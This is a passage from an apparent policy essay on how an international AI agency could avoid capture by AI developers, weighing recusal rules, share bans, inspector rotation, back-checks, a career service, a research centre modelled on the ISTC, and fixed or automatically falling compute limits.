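A longer recusal period would exclude many more specialists from their former employer's cases. If specialists stay for seven years, about 29 join each year. If 60% of them come from one developer, a one-year rule would exclude only about 17 people from that developer's cases at any time, but old loyalties could outlast the rule, as they did among the SEC's accountants. A five-year rule would exclude about 86. In the agency's first year everybody would be new, so any recusal rule would exclude all 120 specialists who came from that developer. The agency would therefore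 be weakest when it was deciding which techniques to approve and how to interpret the thresholds.

The agency could prevent much of this by hiring no more than a quarter of its specialists from any one developer. At most 50 would then have to stand aside from any one company's cases. The agency could also reserve frontier researchers for work that only they can do, such as judging new training techniques, and hire electrical engineers, accountants and chip specialists to inspect power records and hardware.

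### Rules in combination

No single staffing rule covers all the routes to capture. The rules most often proposed would leave the following gaps.

| Rule | What it would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Remove a direct financial stake | Loyalty and the hope of a later job |
| Recusal | Keep staff off former employers' cases | Decisions on limits that affect every developer |
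| Paid cooling-off | Delay the reward of an industry job | Favours to a company willing to wait |
| Mixed-nationality teams | Let each government's inspector check the other's | Relaxations that both governments want |
| Rotation | Prevent close ties with one site's staff | An outlook that all inspectors share |
| Back-checks | Expose false measurements | Honest but biased opinions |
| Career service | Reduce the need for industry recruits | Staff attachment to the agency's past decisions |
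| Public reasons for a higher threshold | Let outsiders challenge the change | Decisions that remain secret |

The cheapest staffing rule would be a ban on owning shares in AI developers. Recruits would have to sell their shares before they started, because someone with shares in one developer has a reason to favour it and to be harsh with its rivals. The ban should also cover spouses, and shares in chip makers and data-centre operators, which would gain from lenient decisions too.

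International AI bodies have not yet adopted basic rules of this kind. The United Nations set up a panel of 40 experts to report on AI. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the panel's first report named four donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They say these omissions are not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish members' interests and to have a committee that can apply recusal rules. Dignum is not a hostile critic, since she sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

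If specialists served seven years on average and everyone who left the agency received full pay for a one-year waiting period, the waiting periods would add a seventh to the cost of specialists' salaries. For 200 specialists paid $200,000 each, salaries would cost $40 million a year and waiting periods $5.7 million, which a group of governments could afford. The waiting period should apply to jobs at the same companies as the rule on shares.

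**Teams and rotation.** These rules draw on the same pool of inspectors. In the example where 80 specialists may judge the largest developer's cases, suppose that 60 are American and 20 are Chinese. The agency could then form at most 20 joint teams with one inspector from each country. If it also barred inspectors from returning to a site within two years, a developer with a few large sites might exhaust the list of Chinese inspectors. The host state's right to refuse inspectors could shorten that list further. An agency should test its full set of rules against its actual staff list before adopting them, because rules that look reasonable one by one could together leave nobody eligible.

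**Back-checks.** Repeating a fifth of all inspections would take about a sixth of the inspectors' total time. The people who repeat inspections should report to a different superior from the original inspectors, and preferably come from a different national service, so that they do not protect their colleagues. For matters of opinion, the agency could have two reviewers work separately on the same file and publish how often they disagree.

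An agency with a career service that trained its own experts would need fewer recruits from developers. If specialists stayed for 20 years on average, it would replace ten a year instead of 29, and a three-year apprenticeship would have only 30 trainees at a time. Inspectors with long careers ahead of them would also have more to lose if they were caught in misconduct. Trainees could practise on training runs below 10²² FLOP, though some problems of large runs never appear at that scale.

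The main drawback of training apprentices is the time it takes. An agency that started 20 apprentices a year could fill half of its 200 posts with them by the end of its seventh year. Until then, developers' former employees would have to do the work, and they would presumably teach the apprentices and pass on their view of what is normal. Long careers can also make officials reluctant to admit that an earlier approval was a mistake. The OPCW already helps to train possible inspectors from countries with little chemical industry. An AI agency that did the same would gain recruits who had never worked for a developer, and might answer some of the objections that certain regions are under-represented.

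**Public reasons.** Only this rule directly covers the decision that would matter most, which is whether to raise a threshold. Before raising one, the agency would publish its evidence, name whoever supplied it, explain what had changed since the old limit was set and include any dissent by its own staff. A critic could then apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel smoothed over its members' disagreements and relied heavily on developers' evidence while warning about such reliance. The agency could not publish details that would help someone train a dangerous model, so it would have to share those in confidence with reviewers from several governments.

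If the agency had to phase these rules in, the sale of shares, the hiring limit and back-checks should come first, because they need few extra specialists and would work in the first year. Long recusals and strict rotation would be safer to introduce once the career service had produced enough people to make them practical.

### A research centre for displaced specialists

An older programme offers a way to widen the pool. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, because they feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The centre paid scientists for civilian research, mostly at the institutes where they already worked, so they did not have to emigrate or change profession to earn a living.

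A similar centre could pay AI researchers who lost their jobs in a halt to study the safety of existing models or build verification tools. Supporting 500 of them at $200,000 each would cost $100 million a year. It would discourage them from joining a secret project, which was the original purpose of the Moscow centre. Researchers could also work there before joining the agency. Someone who became an inspector after three years at the centre would have spent that time away from her old company, so her recusal could be shorter. Inspectors who left the agency could also go to the centre instead of a developer.

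The Moscow centre's success is hard to measure, since nobody can count the scientists who would have sold their skills without it. Such a body also depends on its hosts, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan after Russia withdrew. An AI centre would have a further problem, because research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable. Its managers would need to apply the treaty's research limits to their own staff, many of whom would know more about the subject than the managers.

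### Fixed limits and automatic measurement

An agency could also make fewer decisions that companies would want to influence. An inspector who only compares a meter reading with a number in a treaty has less to offer a company than one who judges whether a technique is safe. Laffont and Tirole's model supports this approach.

The IAEA relies on instruments where it can. Under its model agreement, the agency is to prefer instruments at strategic points, use random sampling, and state its conclusion about each area as an amount of nuclear material unaccounted for, with a margin of error. The agreement also exempts small quantities, such as one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total per country. The Board of Governors may raise these amounts, but only if the increase applies uniformly to all countries. An AI treaty could copy that condition, so that no developer could obtain a higher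 threshold for itself alone.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states could check rules on data-centre computation by installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and by building a data centre that all parties had inspected, where they could run checks without seeing each other's secrets. The proposal is meant to work even if companies spread training across many small sites and algorithms improve quickly. But the researchers judge that such rules can't be verified today and would become verifiable only after about five years of serious effort, so an agency created sooner would have to rely more on people.

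Even good meters leave gaps that someone must interpret. Sixteen H100 chips need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 32 chip-years of work. If the records of a data centre with 10,000 such chips left 1% of a year's computing unexplained, the gap would be 100 chip-years, enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times the legal limit for a training run. An official would have to decide whether the gap came from faulty sensors, maintenance or a hidden run, and she would ask the data centre's engineers first.

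Fixed limits also become outdated. Scher and colleagues set their limit conservatively because, they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. But they estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only five times the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could legally train a model of similar ability after about a year and a half. If nobody had discretion to change the limit, it would then protect developers better than a captured official could.

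A treaty could deal with this by lowering the limit automatically. If it fell by a factor of three each year, the 10²⁴ ceiling would be about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and would reach the 10²² threshold for monitoring after a little over four. Delay would then favour safety, and a developer that wanted to pause the reductions would have to argue for it in public. But the rate would be a guess, and if the ban on research worked well, the limit would fall faster than algorithms improved and the treaty would outlaw harmless models. Companies would then have a strong case for an exception, and the agency would have to use its judgement again.

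Different procedures for tightening and loosening limits would keep some flexibility. The Director-General could lower a limit at once, and the change would stand unless a large majority of the Council reversed it, instead of lapsing after 30 days. Raising a limit would require published reasons, several months' notice and an outside review. But an overcautious Director-General would be hard to overrule, and a government that thought the limits absurd might leave the treaty.

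Automatic measurement would also shift some influence to whoever designs the instruments. Few people outside the chip industry could build a reliable meter into an AI chip, and a manufacturer might prefer one that missed certain kinds of computing or could be switched off for maintenance. The agency would need its own chip engineers to find such weaknesses, and those engineers would probably have worked for the manufacturer.
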